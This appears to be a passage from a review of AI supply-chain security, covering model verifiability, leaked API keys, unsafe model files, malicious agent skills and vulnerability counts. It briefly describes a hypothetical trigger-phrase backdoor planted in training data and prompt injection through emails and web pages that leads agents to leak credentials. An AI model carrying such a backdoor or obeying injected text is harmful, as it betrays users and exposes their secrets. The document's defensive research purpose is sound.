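Verifiability means that an outsider can confirm that a model is what its producer claims. Suppose a company downloads an open model, and the publisher lists the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte. If the company computes the same hash from its own copy, and the listed hash is genuine, it can be confident that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the hash.

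Suppose that a month earlier an intruder in the publisher's training cluster had added a few hundred examples that taught the model to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. The publisher would have computed the hash from the finished weights, including the backdoor, so the company's copy would still match.

People can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and comparing the results. This doesn't normally work for trained models, because processors add numbers in varying order and rounding makes the order matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences build up over millions of training steps, so two runs without tampering produce different weights and hashes, and a mismatch after retraining is not evidence of tampering.

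A signed attestation helps only if the signer and the training environment are trustworthy, because an intruder who controls either can obtain a valid signature for a poisoned run. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes for repeatable steps, such as data preparation, and attestations only for the training itself. Statistical comparison of repeated runs and attestation by secure hardware might also help, but neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

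Perfectly repeatable training would expose an intruder who added examples during the run, because a rerun on the declared dataset would produce a different model. It would not expose poisoned examples already in the declared dataset, because the rerun would reproduce the backdoor. Ordinary software has the same limit, as the Tensorlake release showed.

Versioning means recording a working combination of parts so that it can be restored later. An adapter needs the exact model it was trained on, and a search index needs the embedding model that produced it (the model that turns text into numbers for searching). Package managers don't record these dependencies. An operator who updates the embedding model can keep using the old index without seeing an error message.

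A provider can also change a model that customers use over the internet. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, a customer can restore its own prompts and filters but not the model it tuned them for.

Observability means being able to detect a change in behaviour and trace it to a cause. In one of the paper's examples, a team rebuilds its search index, tightens an output filter and edits the agent's instructions within two weeks. Answers get worse, but the servers are fast and report no errors, so the monitoring screens look normal. Labelling each answer with the versions of the parts that produced it would narrow the search for the cause.

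Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a model and everything later made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a training dataset of about five billion captioned images, contained over 1,000 items of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software tracked which models those were. A bill of materials can list one product's components, but current versions don't link a dataset to all the models derived from it.

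The case for treating verifiability and traceability as security problems is stronger. The stale index and the declining answers bear on security because a team that can't explain an innocent change in behaviour will struggle to recognise a malicious one, even though neither example involves an attacker and both might pass for ordinary reliability problems. Cesarano and Monperrus trace all four gaps to the randomness of training, which seems too simple. As they acknowledge, providers also have commercial and legal reasons to hide what went into their models, and better engineering would not remove those reasons.

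### The OWASP and MITRE ATLAS lists

OWASP (2026) published its current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Prompt injection is still first and disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe, rose from sixth to third, and supply-chain risk fell from third to fourth.

OWASP's 2026 ranking of LLM risks was its first to combine a vote among practitioners with data on real incidents. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the data for one-quarter, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that good defences keep successful attacks out of the databases. That may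 be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrate the risk, or if nobody files a report when an agent follows instructions in a malicious email.

The databases are a poor guide to everyday lapses for a similar reason. A key left in a company's code repository is not a flaw in a product, so it rarely gets an entry. A separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, includes leaked credentials under identity and privilege abuse.

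MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by the tactics used as an attack unfolds, but doesn't rank them. Batzolis and colleagues consider it well suited to threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a system, but note that it doesn't cover the retirement of old systems. A team relying on ATLAS alone could overlook a discontinued agent whose keys still work. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps all ten risks to ATLAS, which makes the two resources easy to use together.

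### Which human errors the models represent

SLSA and the attack taxonomy cover errors well when attackers can exploit them in a recognisable way. For example, the taxonomy has a category for the reuse of abandoned names, which fits the npm flaw that exposed maintainers who renamed their projects. Both largely omit errors that unfold over time and mistaken beliefs about someone else's duties.

| Error | SLSA | Ladisa and colleagues |
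|---|---|---|
| Mistyping a package name | Listed, not addressed | Typosquatting |
| Approving a change unread | Listed, not addressed | Malicious merge request |
| Rotating a leaked key incompletely | Only a malicious upload that follows | Only the thief's use of the key |
| Misreading a vendor agreement | Absent | Absent |

Suppose the developer who put off replacing her leaked key gets to it on Monday. She gives the three services a new key but leaves the old one valid because she isn't sure what else uses it. Her team believes the problem is fixed. In both models, the situation is the same as on Friday: an attacker has a working credential. Neither model includes how long the credential has worked or who thinks it has stopped working, although the delay can decide the outcome. TeamPCP, for example, used its stolen Trivy token three weeks after taking it.

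A misread agreement is even harder to represent. The company might rent a managed gateway for its model requests and assume that the vendor installs security updates, when the contract leaves them to the customer. No attacker or malicious code is involved yet, and the company's own threat model would contain the same error, because it would put the updates on the vendor's side of the trust boundary. Batzolis and colleagues come closest to covering this case by marking three handoffs, points where responsibility passes from one party to another and where such a misunderstanding could arise. The company still has to find out whether both parties understand the handoff in the same way.

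SLSA prioritises controls that organisations can automate, because they can't rely on every team to do the right thing. Automation works when an error leaves a trace that a program can check, such as a package built from an unexpected source repository. It can also catch an old key that still works after being replaced, if somebody thinks to test for it. If a company misreads its contract about who installs updates, the mistake may leave no trace until the company asks the vendor.

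## Measurements of leaked credentials

Neither SLSA nor the attack taxonomy accounts for how long a leaked key keeps working. Researchers can measure this by searching public code and websites for keys and sending the provider a harmless request, which often shows whether a key still works. The first large study, by Meli and colleagues (2019), covered billions of files on GitHub and found thousands of new keys leaking every day. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that many of these keys still worked long after developers had committed them.

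Figures on leaked credentials may count strings that look like keys, keys that still work, working keys that open something important, or keys that strangers have abused, and these quantities are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a scanner flags 100 strings in the email-agent company's code that look like keys. Most are test values or revoked keys, and only 20 still work. Three of those 20 open something important, such as the customer database, and the rest belong to old experiments. Strangers may have abused one of the three, or none. Researchers need an answer from the provider to tell whether a key works, its permissions to tell what it opens, and a log of who used it to tell whether it was abused, but few large studies examine such logs.

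### Keys on live websites and in apps

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for leaked keys. They used a September 2025 crawl that loaded each page as a browser would and saved every file it received. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, identified strings that matched the format of a known type of key. For 14 services, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud service AWS and the payment company Stripe, the researchers then checked with the provider whether each key worked.

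TruffleHog found about 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 (0.09%) worked. The share is so small mainly because some GitHub tokens are 40-character strings with no distinctive prefix, and similar strings, such as session numbers and file fingerprints, are common on the web. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, which had the same problem, about 21% of the candidates worked. For OpenAI, 181 of 1,037 candidates worked, and most of the others were apparently well-formed keys that had stopped working before the test.

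The 1,748 keys are a minimum, since the scanner recognised 557 types of credential and the researchers tested only 14 services. The number of affected websites, 9,804, is a poor guide to how many people made a mistake, because one outside supplier's script put a single key on thousands of sites.

JavaScript files accounted for 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles. A bundle is a file in which a build tool combines many scripts so that a page loads faster. Suppose the developer at the email-agent company makes a web page for customers. She follows the usual advice and stores her key in an environment variable, a setting on the build machine, so that her code contains only the variable's name. When the build tool makes the bundle, it replaces the name with the key, and the server sends the bundle to every visitor. Anyone who opens the page's files can then copy the key, even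 though a scan of her source code would not find it.

To avoid leaking credentials, build tools normally copy a variable into the bundle only if its name starts with an agreed prefix, such as NEXT_PUBLIC_. One site owner told the researchers that a plug-in had overridden the rule and copied every variable. Another had typed PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN instead of CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN.

Demir and colleagues conclude that scanning source code would miss most of these exposures. The mechanism makes that plausible, but they examined live pages, not the owners' source code. A key that a developer types directly into a script also ends up in the bundle, and a source scanner could have caught it. It is therefore uncertain what share of the exposures only a scan of the finished site would find.

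The researchers searched earlier crawls, going back up to five years, for the first 15 characters of each working key to find out how long it had been public. The average was 12 months. This probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts, because a snapshot is more likely to catch long-lived leaks. If ten keys leak every month, and their owners revoke nine within a day and leave the tenth for a year, a snapshot on a random day will include about 12 of the long-lived keys and seldom any of the others. However, the keys were still public when the researchers found them, so their final lifetimes will be longer than those measured.

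The researchers then emailed the owners. More than half of the emails bounced, but the rest reached 1,729 sites. In 14 days the number of keys visible on those sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. Without a warning, only about 10% would disappear in a month. There was no control group, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Owners were much less likely to revoke a key than to take it off the page. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26% in the same two weeks, from 1,175 to 865. Removing a key without revoking it is only a partial fix, since old copies of the page may survive in caches and archives. By day 172 the number of working keys had fallen to 660, but the number of visible keys had risen again to 1,019. Demir and colleagues suspect that keys were re-exposed by accident. That could easily happen if an owner removed a key from the bundle but not from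 the build settings, because the next build would put it back.

Some iPhone apps expose access to AI models in a similar way. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) routed the internet traffic of 444 apps with AI features through their own computer and replayed the requests to see whether the servers would accept them. An attacker could do the same with their own phone. The researchers found exposed credentials or open access in 282 apps (64%) and confirmed that 146 were fully exploitable.

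Only 19% of the affected apps sent an ordinary API key. Another 33% used the developer's own server, which forwarded requests to the model without checking who sent them, and 48% used temporary tokens that the researchers could capture. Some of these tokens were valid for up to 100 years. Three months after the researchers notified the developers, 28% of the affected apps showed signs of a fix. When a server accepts requests from anyone, there is no key to revoke, so the developer has to change how the app works.

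### Debug printing and copied agent skills

Agent skills can leak a key that nobody has published. When an agent uses a skill, it runs the skill's script. The agent software then adds whatever the script prints, including any key, to the model's context (the text that the model works from) so that the model has the result.

When testing a program, developers often print a login token to check that it has arrived. In most programs, the token appears only on the developer's screen. But if a developer publishes an agent skill without removing the print statement, each user's token enters the model's context and, unless the model runs in-house, goes to the model provider. The model may also repeat the token to anyone whose instructions reach it, including the author of a web page that the agent reads.

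Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the code and instructions to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox containing fake keys, three times on its normal task and three times with an attack hidden in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously. They found credential problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and judged 437 of these negligent and 83 malicious.

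Debug printing and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the negligent skills, or 73.5%. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the user's access token and the refresh token. A refresh token can be enough to obtain new access tokens later.

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable because they exposed keys while running. Those keys were the researchers' own fakes, so 466 is the number of skills that could leak a user's key, not the number of keys that have leaked. Only 107 skills had keys written into their published files. Chen and colleagues also say that most leaks occur in routine use, which seems too strong, since 237 of the negligent skills leaked reliably only when the researchers attacked them. The method could also miss problems, for example in code that stays inactive during a two-minute test.

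After the researchers reported the skills, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with keys in published files. However, the same keys remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is a copy of a code repository under another account, and deleting a key from the original does not delete it from the fork. To remove a key from public view, the owner would have to find every copy and persuade each holder to delete it. The owner can instead revoke the key at the provider, which makes every copy useless.

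Keys also get copied into training data. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports 8,482 working AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets on Hugging Face. Most of these datasets are snapshots of public code repackaged for training models, and a developer who removes a key from her repository is unlikely to know that the snapshots exist.

### GitGuardian's count of public code

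GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026) reports the largest count, 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells leak detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Its total is the number of strings its detectors flagged, the first of the four quantities, and includes many that nobody has confirmed as working keys.

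Such a count depends on the detectors. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but the chart in GitGuardian's new edition shows 21 million for that year. Measured against the earlier figure, growth in 2025 would be 21% instead of 34%. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly, and the higher total does not necessarily mean that developers have become more careless.

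Leaked secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81% to 1.28 million in GitGuardian's count. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides often tell users to put their keys directly into these files.

GitGuardian found that commits co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. Dividing all the secrets by all the commits gives almost exactly 1.5%, so the rate appears to be the number of secrets per hundred commits, and a commit containing five keys would count five times. If commits made with Claude Code are typically twice as long as other commits, they will therefore have twice the leak rate even if each line of code is just as safe.

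The developers may also differ. More than half of the people active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, and beginners may both rely more on assistants and leak more keys. People who use Claude Code may also write more programs that need keys. The assistant could still be part of the cause, but a fair test would compare similar developers doing similar work with and without it. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and can override warnings.

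Chen and colleagues' evidence on AI assistance has a similar weakness. They found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases with keys in published files, and suggest that coding assistants spread the problem. Showing this would require a comparison with skills that leak nothing, whose developers may use assistants just as often.

GitGuardian's data on persistence are more informative because the company retested the same secrets over time. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked. A year earlier the figure had been nearly 70%, so only a few percent of the original group stopped working between the two tests. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a secret will break something in production.

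A retest can cover only secrets that a program can check. According to GitGuardian, 46% of critical secrets have no automatic check, often because they are plain passwords or private keys that don't indicate which system they open. A security team that dealt only with confirmed secrets would ignore these.

### What the working keys open

Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. The figure for AWS in Demir and colleagues' study was 19%. The two results are compatible because Truffle Security retested only keys that had worked when it first found them, while Demir and colleagues started with every string in the right format, including keys whose owners had revoked them long before.

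Only 768 of the 9,308 working keys, about 8%, gave full control of an account that Truffle Security could link to a company. Many of the others seem to belong to forgotten experiments. The median July bill was three cents among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could see, so many owners had little reason to remember their keys, although nine accounts had spent more than $10,000. Among the keys whose creation date it could see, the median age was five years.

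The figure of 768 is probably too low, because Truffle Security often needed a powerful key to read the owner's contact details and may have missed companies whose leaked keys were weaker. Truffle Security published the research to launch a product that traces what a leaked key can reach, but it did separate working keys from important ones, a distinction that a seller of leak detection might have preferred to leave vague.

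Demir and colleagues examined what 119 working GitHub tokens could access. Together, the tokens gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, and some gave access to none. Twenty tokens could publish packages, so someone who found one on a web page could use it to start a supply-chain attack.

Owners do not always know what their credentials can do. One token belonged to a developer of radio-transmitter firmware that many drone and toy makers use. He told the researchers that the token could only read public code, but when he checked, he found that it had full access and revoked it.

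For its *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz examined the firms on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found confirmed leaks at 65% of the remaining firms. It searched places that ordinary scanners often skip, including deleted forks, build logs and employees' personal repositories. One company with no public repositories of its own had still leaked a secret.

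A company counts towards the 65% if a single employee leaked a single key, so the figure does not show how careless these firms are overall. Wiz gives no comparable figure for other industries. Some of the keys were clearly important. One, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork, gave access to about 1,000 private models, and others exposed the training data of many private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

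### Planted keys and the time to first use

To find out what happens after a leak, researchers plant their own keys and record who uses them. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes an early test. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports on one by Cybenari, and Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) covers another by Clutch Security. In Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a start-up put AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours.

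| Test | Place | First use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | GitHub | 1 minute |
| Cybenari (ThreatDown) | GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Cybenari | PyPI | 119 seconds |
| Cybenari | npm | 60 seconds |
| Clutch Security (Help Net Security) | GitHub, Docker Hub | A few minutes |
| Clutch Security | PyPI | Several hours |
| Codatus | GitHub | 6 minutes |

The two results for PyPI are far apart, so the exact times in such small tests deserve little weight. In all four tests on GitHub, though, somebody used a key within minutes. If the email-agent company's repository had been public, the developer who deleted her settings file after an hour would have been too late.

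Outsiders used Codatus' keys 139 times, but 134 of these uses only checked whether a key worked, so the first use of a leaked key is not necessarily abuse. The other five came from one machine that listed the servers and databases in the account, which looks like preparation for an attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that entire companies exist to scan for leaked credentials. Some people who look for leaked keys want to warn the owner, and others may be collecting keys to use or sell later.

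Hiding the repository again did not help much, since 38 of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made it private. GitHub's scanner notified AWS, which restricted the keys, but the restrictions took between 4.5 and 9 hours to arrive. According to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, they also still allow many damaging actions. Codatus had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it was about to launch a product that warns customers when a repository becomes public, but its own data show very little activity beyond checking the keys.

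Experiments with planted keys may also underestimate abuse. Unit 42 found that attackers can probably recognise and avoid AWS accounts that researchers use repeatedly, and it had to design its experiment so that nobody could trace the keys back to it. Attackers who are fooled may still leave quickly when they find an empty account, whereas a real company's account would give them a reason to stay.

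Keys for AI models are valuable even when they give no access to data, because a thief can use the model or sell access to it and leave the owner with the bill. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) with GPT-5.4. The researchers had posted the key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share access to models, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains. The result therefore does not show how soon a thief would find a key leaked by accident.

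Liu and colleagues also tested routers, services that pass an agent's requests on to model providers and can read everything in them. They sent planted AWS keys through 400 free routers, and 17 later touched the keys. When the researchers ran poorly secured relays as decoys, strangers' coding agents sent 99 credentials through them. If a badly written skill prints a key into a model's context, the key could reach an outsider in the same way.

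In real incidents, the delay between leak and abuse can be just as short. Unit 42 has handled cases in which criminals added exposed AI keys to a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. Companies usually call in incident responders when losses are large, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens to the average leaked key.

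## Measurements of dependencies, shared models and agent extensions

A company can search its own files for leaked keys, but other people wrote most of the code it runs. Cesarano and Monperrus, who described the four integrity gaps, also measured how much outside code an AI system can involve. They listed the jobs software does in such a system, such as training models or storing documents for search, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only the 48 projects for which a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that somebody uses them in production.

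The study took one release of each of the 48 projects and used the standard package managers to find every package it depends on, directly or indirectly. The projects name 4,664 packages directly, and the full set comes to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Nearly four-fifths of that code therefore comes from packages that the projects' users did not choose.

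No ordinary company runs all 48 projects, so the email-agent company's total would be much smaller. But the count is too low in other ways, because it leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, and software that a program needs only while running, such as graphics drivers. More than half of the 82.6 million lines belong to general infrastructure, such as tools for running and monitoring servers, which has little to do with AI itself.

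The count measures exposure to malicious packages. Suppose that each of the 11,508 packages independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of delivering malicious code in a given year. The chance of at least one such delivery would be 1 − 0.99999^11,508, or about 10.9%, compared with 0.1% for a system with 100 packages. I invented the 1 in 100,000 figure for this example. The count does not measure the real probability, which must differ greatly between a closely watched package and an abandoned one.

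A developer who copies a package's code into her own project lowers the dependency count but makes the system less secure, because she stops receiving the package's updates.

### Advisories for software that uses language models

Security advisories show which flaws people have reported. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "llm" or "openai". They discarded those about unrelated packages, drew 100 at random from the rest, and sorted those 100 by hand into OWASP's risk categories.

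The most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories were long-known ones: code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization, or rebuilding an object from untrusted data (22). The researchers found no new kind of coding error, partly because advisories classify weaknesses using an existing catalogue, so a new kind would probably be filed under the closest existing category.

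The way attackers reach the old errors does look new. In seven of the 100 advisories, text from an attacker could influence the model, the software failed to check the model's output, and the output could trigger an action such as running a command. Programmers have long known not to pass unchecked input to a command line, but they may not think of their own model's output as untrusted input.

Shifat and colleagues put 44 of the 100 advisories under supply-chain risk, a category that includes ordinary flaws in components that other software depends on as well as packages poisoned by attackers. Command injection was the weakness that most often accompanied supply-chain risk. About a fifth of the 295 advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. The study had no comparison group of other software, so it can't show whether LLM software is worse than average. It also covers only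 disclosed flaws.

### Model files that can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the machine that loads the file. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than about a year old and had over 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%).

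Other models come with separate Python code that has to run before the model works. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,697 such repositories among 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The user normally has to allow this code by changing a setting called trust_remote_code. The two percentages cover different populations, so they can't be added together.

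Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files in Qin and colleagues' study, and labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Neither figure is a count of malicious models, and the scanner raises many false alarms. In a separate test, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Qin and colleagues had a reason to look for such faults because they were presenting a rival scanner. Even so, a developer who sees warnings on a quarter of harmless models will probably learn to ignore them.

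Changing a model's file format gives only limited protection. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code despite features advertised as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras framework. A file that describes a whole model, not just its weights, still needs a loader to turn the description into working objects, and that loader can have flaws.

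In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scans had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 419 other models from flagged ones, and 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to flagged models. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, only four of which had switched to the Safetensors format.

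The name of a flagged model in a file is weak evidence of danger. The model with the most references was one that Hugging Face provides for automated testing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked at how code loads the models, and identified 554 relevant places in the most common frameworks. In 553 of them, the loading method matched the conditions for the reported flaw. This result covers only code already selected for loading a flagged model, not all 21,313 references.

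In 261 of these places, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard. The researchers did not run the code, and leaving out a setting is dangerous only if the installed version of the framework has an unsafe default. They also report that no usage pattern included a check of the model's origin or hash, but their method extracts frequent patterns, so it could easily miss checks that only a few developers make. The labels also come from automatic scans, so some flagged models may be harmless and some dangerous ones are missing.

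### Agent skills and tool servers

Estimates of the share of bad agent skills run from under 0.1% to over 40%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched skills for patterns that suggest a vulnerability. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the verdicts of the scanners that marketplaces use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read every file of each skill. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran suspicious skills to see what they did. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) looked for skills that hide a harmful payload behind a useful function.

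| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Signs of a vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 12,213 to 62,163, depending on the scanner | Marketplace scanner alerts | 3.8% to 41.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Suspected malice | About 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malice confirmed by running the skill | 157 (0.16%) |
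| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | 134,934 | Hidden malice among flagged skills | 82 (0.06%) |

Five of the scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 flagged cases and used a language model to compare each skill with the software project around it. This context can explain behavior that seems suspicious, such as reading passwords when the project is a password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after the comparison.

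The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest alert rates, and the language model received at most a few hundred lines of each project. An attacker could evade detection by building a convincing project around a malicious skill.

The 157 skills in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues are the firmest evidence of malice, but 157 is a minimum count. The researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial search had marked as suspicious, not the other 94,093. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so there were far fewer attackers than skills. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

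Pandey and colleagues also measured what a skill could do if it, or the agent using it, went wrong. Half of the skills showed signs that they could run shell commands, and 13% showed signs that they could reach credentials. Most of these skills are probably harmless, but a mistake in one could do more damage than the user expects. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of 6,061 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left something out. The list doesn't restrict the skill, and in at least one major agent it only stops the agent from asking the user for confirmation.

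Tool servers are harder to sample because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, out of more than 21,000 that internet scans had detected, and actively tested 414. He found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, and 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to control access. Servers without OAuth are not necessarily insecure, since some may check users another way or offer only public information.

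Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later, which he attributes to developers who deploy quickly without a security review. Many could equally have been short-lived experiments that gave access to nothing valuable.

Official records of MCP flaws are few and easy to miscount. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that only 24 of the 119 records matching its search concerned the protocol, since the abbreviation has other meanings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) added project advisories and issue reports to a similar search and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

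### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

Publicly disclosed flaws normally receive a CVE number, which serves as a shared identifier. More than 100,000 appeared between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to VulnCheck, a security company cited in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites another count of 97,664. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected about 59,000 for the whole year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

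VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. A flaw found this year may have been in the code for a decade, so the total is a better measure of discovery than of how insecure software has become. Part of the increase also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

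Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable. The rate for flaws found with AI was similar in the first half of the year, at 14 of 1,061, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the total number of flaws is now much larger, so the number exploited has also risen. VulnCheck added nearly 500 to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and had added 1,363 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted both figures the same way, the monthly rate of additions has more than doubled since June, when FIRST still expected the urgent part of the patching work to stay flat.

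A flaw that attackers exploit elsewhere may not matter to a particular company. Suppose a scan of the email agent finds three flaws in the PDF reader and its dependencies. One is in the code that opens PDFs, another is in code for creating PDFs, which the agent never uses, and the third is in a tool that runs only during testing. Anyone who can email the company can reach the first flaw, but an emailed PDF can't trigger the other two. How much an attacker can gain from the first flaw depends on where the reader runs, and it may be very little if the reader is in a sandbox without keys or network access.

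The model repositories that Siddiq and colleagues studied contained 128,487 Python files, but only 67,009 could run while a model was loading. A scanner that treats all files alike would also report flaws in code that is not used in loading.

This reasoning works for accidental flaws but not for poisoned packages. The malicious Tensorlake kit ran as soon as a developer installed it, whether or not her program ever called it.

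### Finding flaws and fixing them

For widely used software, fixing flaws now appears to be a bigger bottleneck than finding them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search important software for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026, but only 126 had led to published CVEs. In November, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

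On those numbers, about 4% of the reported flaws have a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. There were 23,000 findings but about 5,000 reports, which suggests that much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears of the flaw, while people check whether a finding is real.

Checking also takes up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. By contrast, Mozilla's engineers connected AI models to their existing testing system, and found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser. Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 flaws in November alone. Both organisations have paid staff and established processes for testing and releasing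 fixes, which many of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's count surely lack.

Finding flaws is still the bottleneck in some cases. Help Net Security points out that AI assistants now write many short-lived programs whose flaws never reach a public database, and nobody may ever look for those flaws.

A published fix also doesn't protect the email-agent company until it installs the new version. If the flaw is in a transitive dependency, the company may first have to wait for the maintainers of the PDF reader to accept the update. The time available to patch seems to be shrinking. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median delay between publication and first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A flood of new flaws could explain part of that fall, because it lowers the average age of the exploited ones, and the number exploited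 within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for patching. Organisations now have to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and with machines reachable from the internet.

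## Experiments and surveys on mistakes by developers and coding assistants

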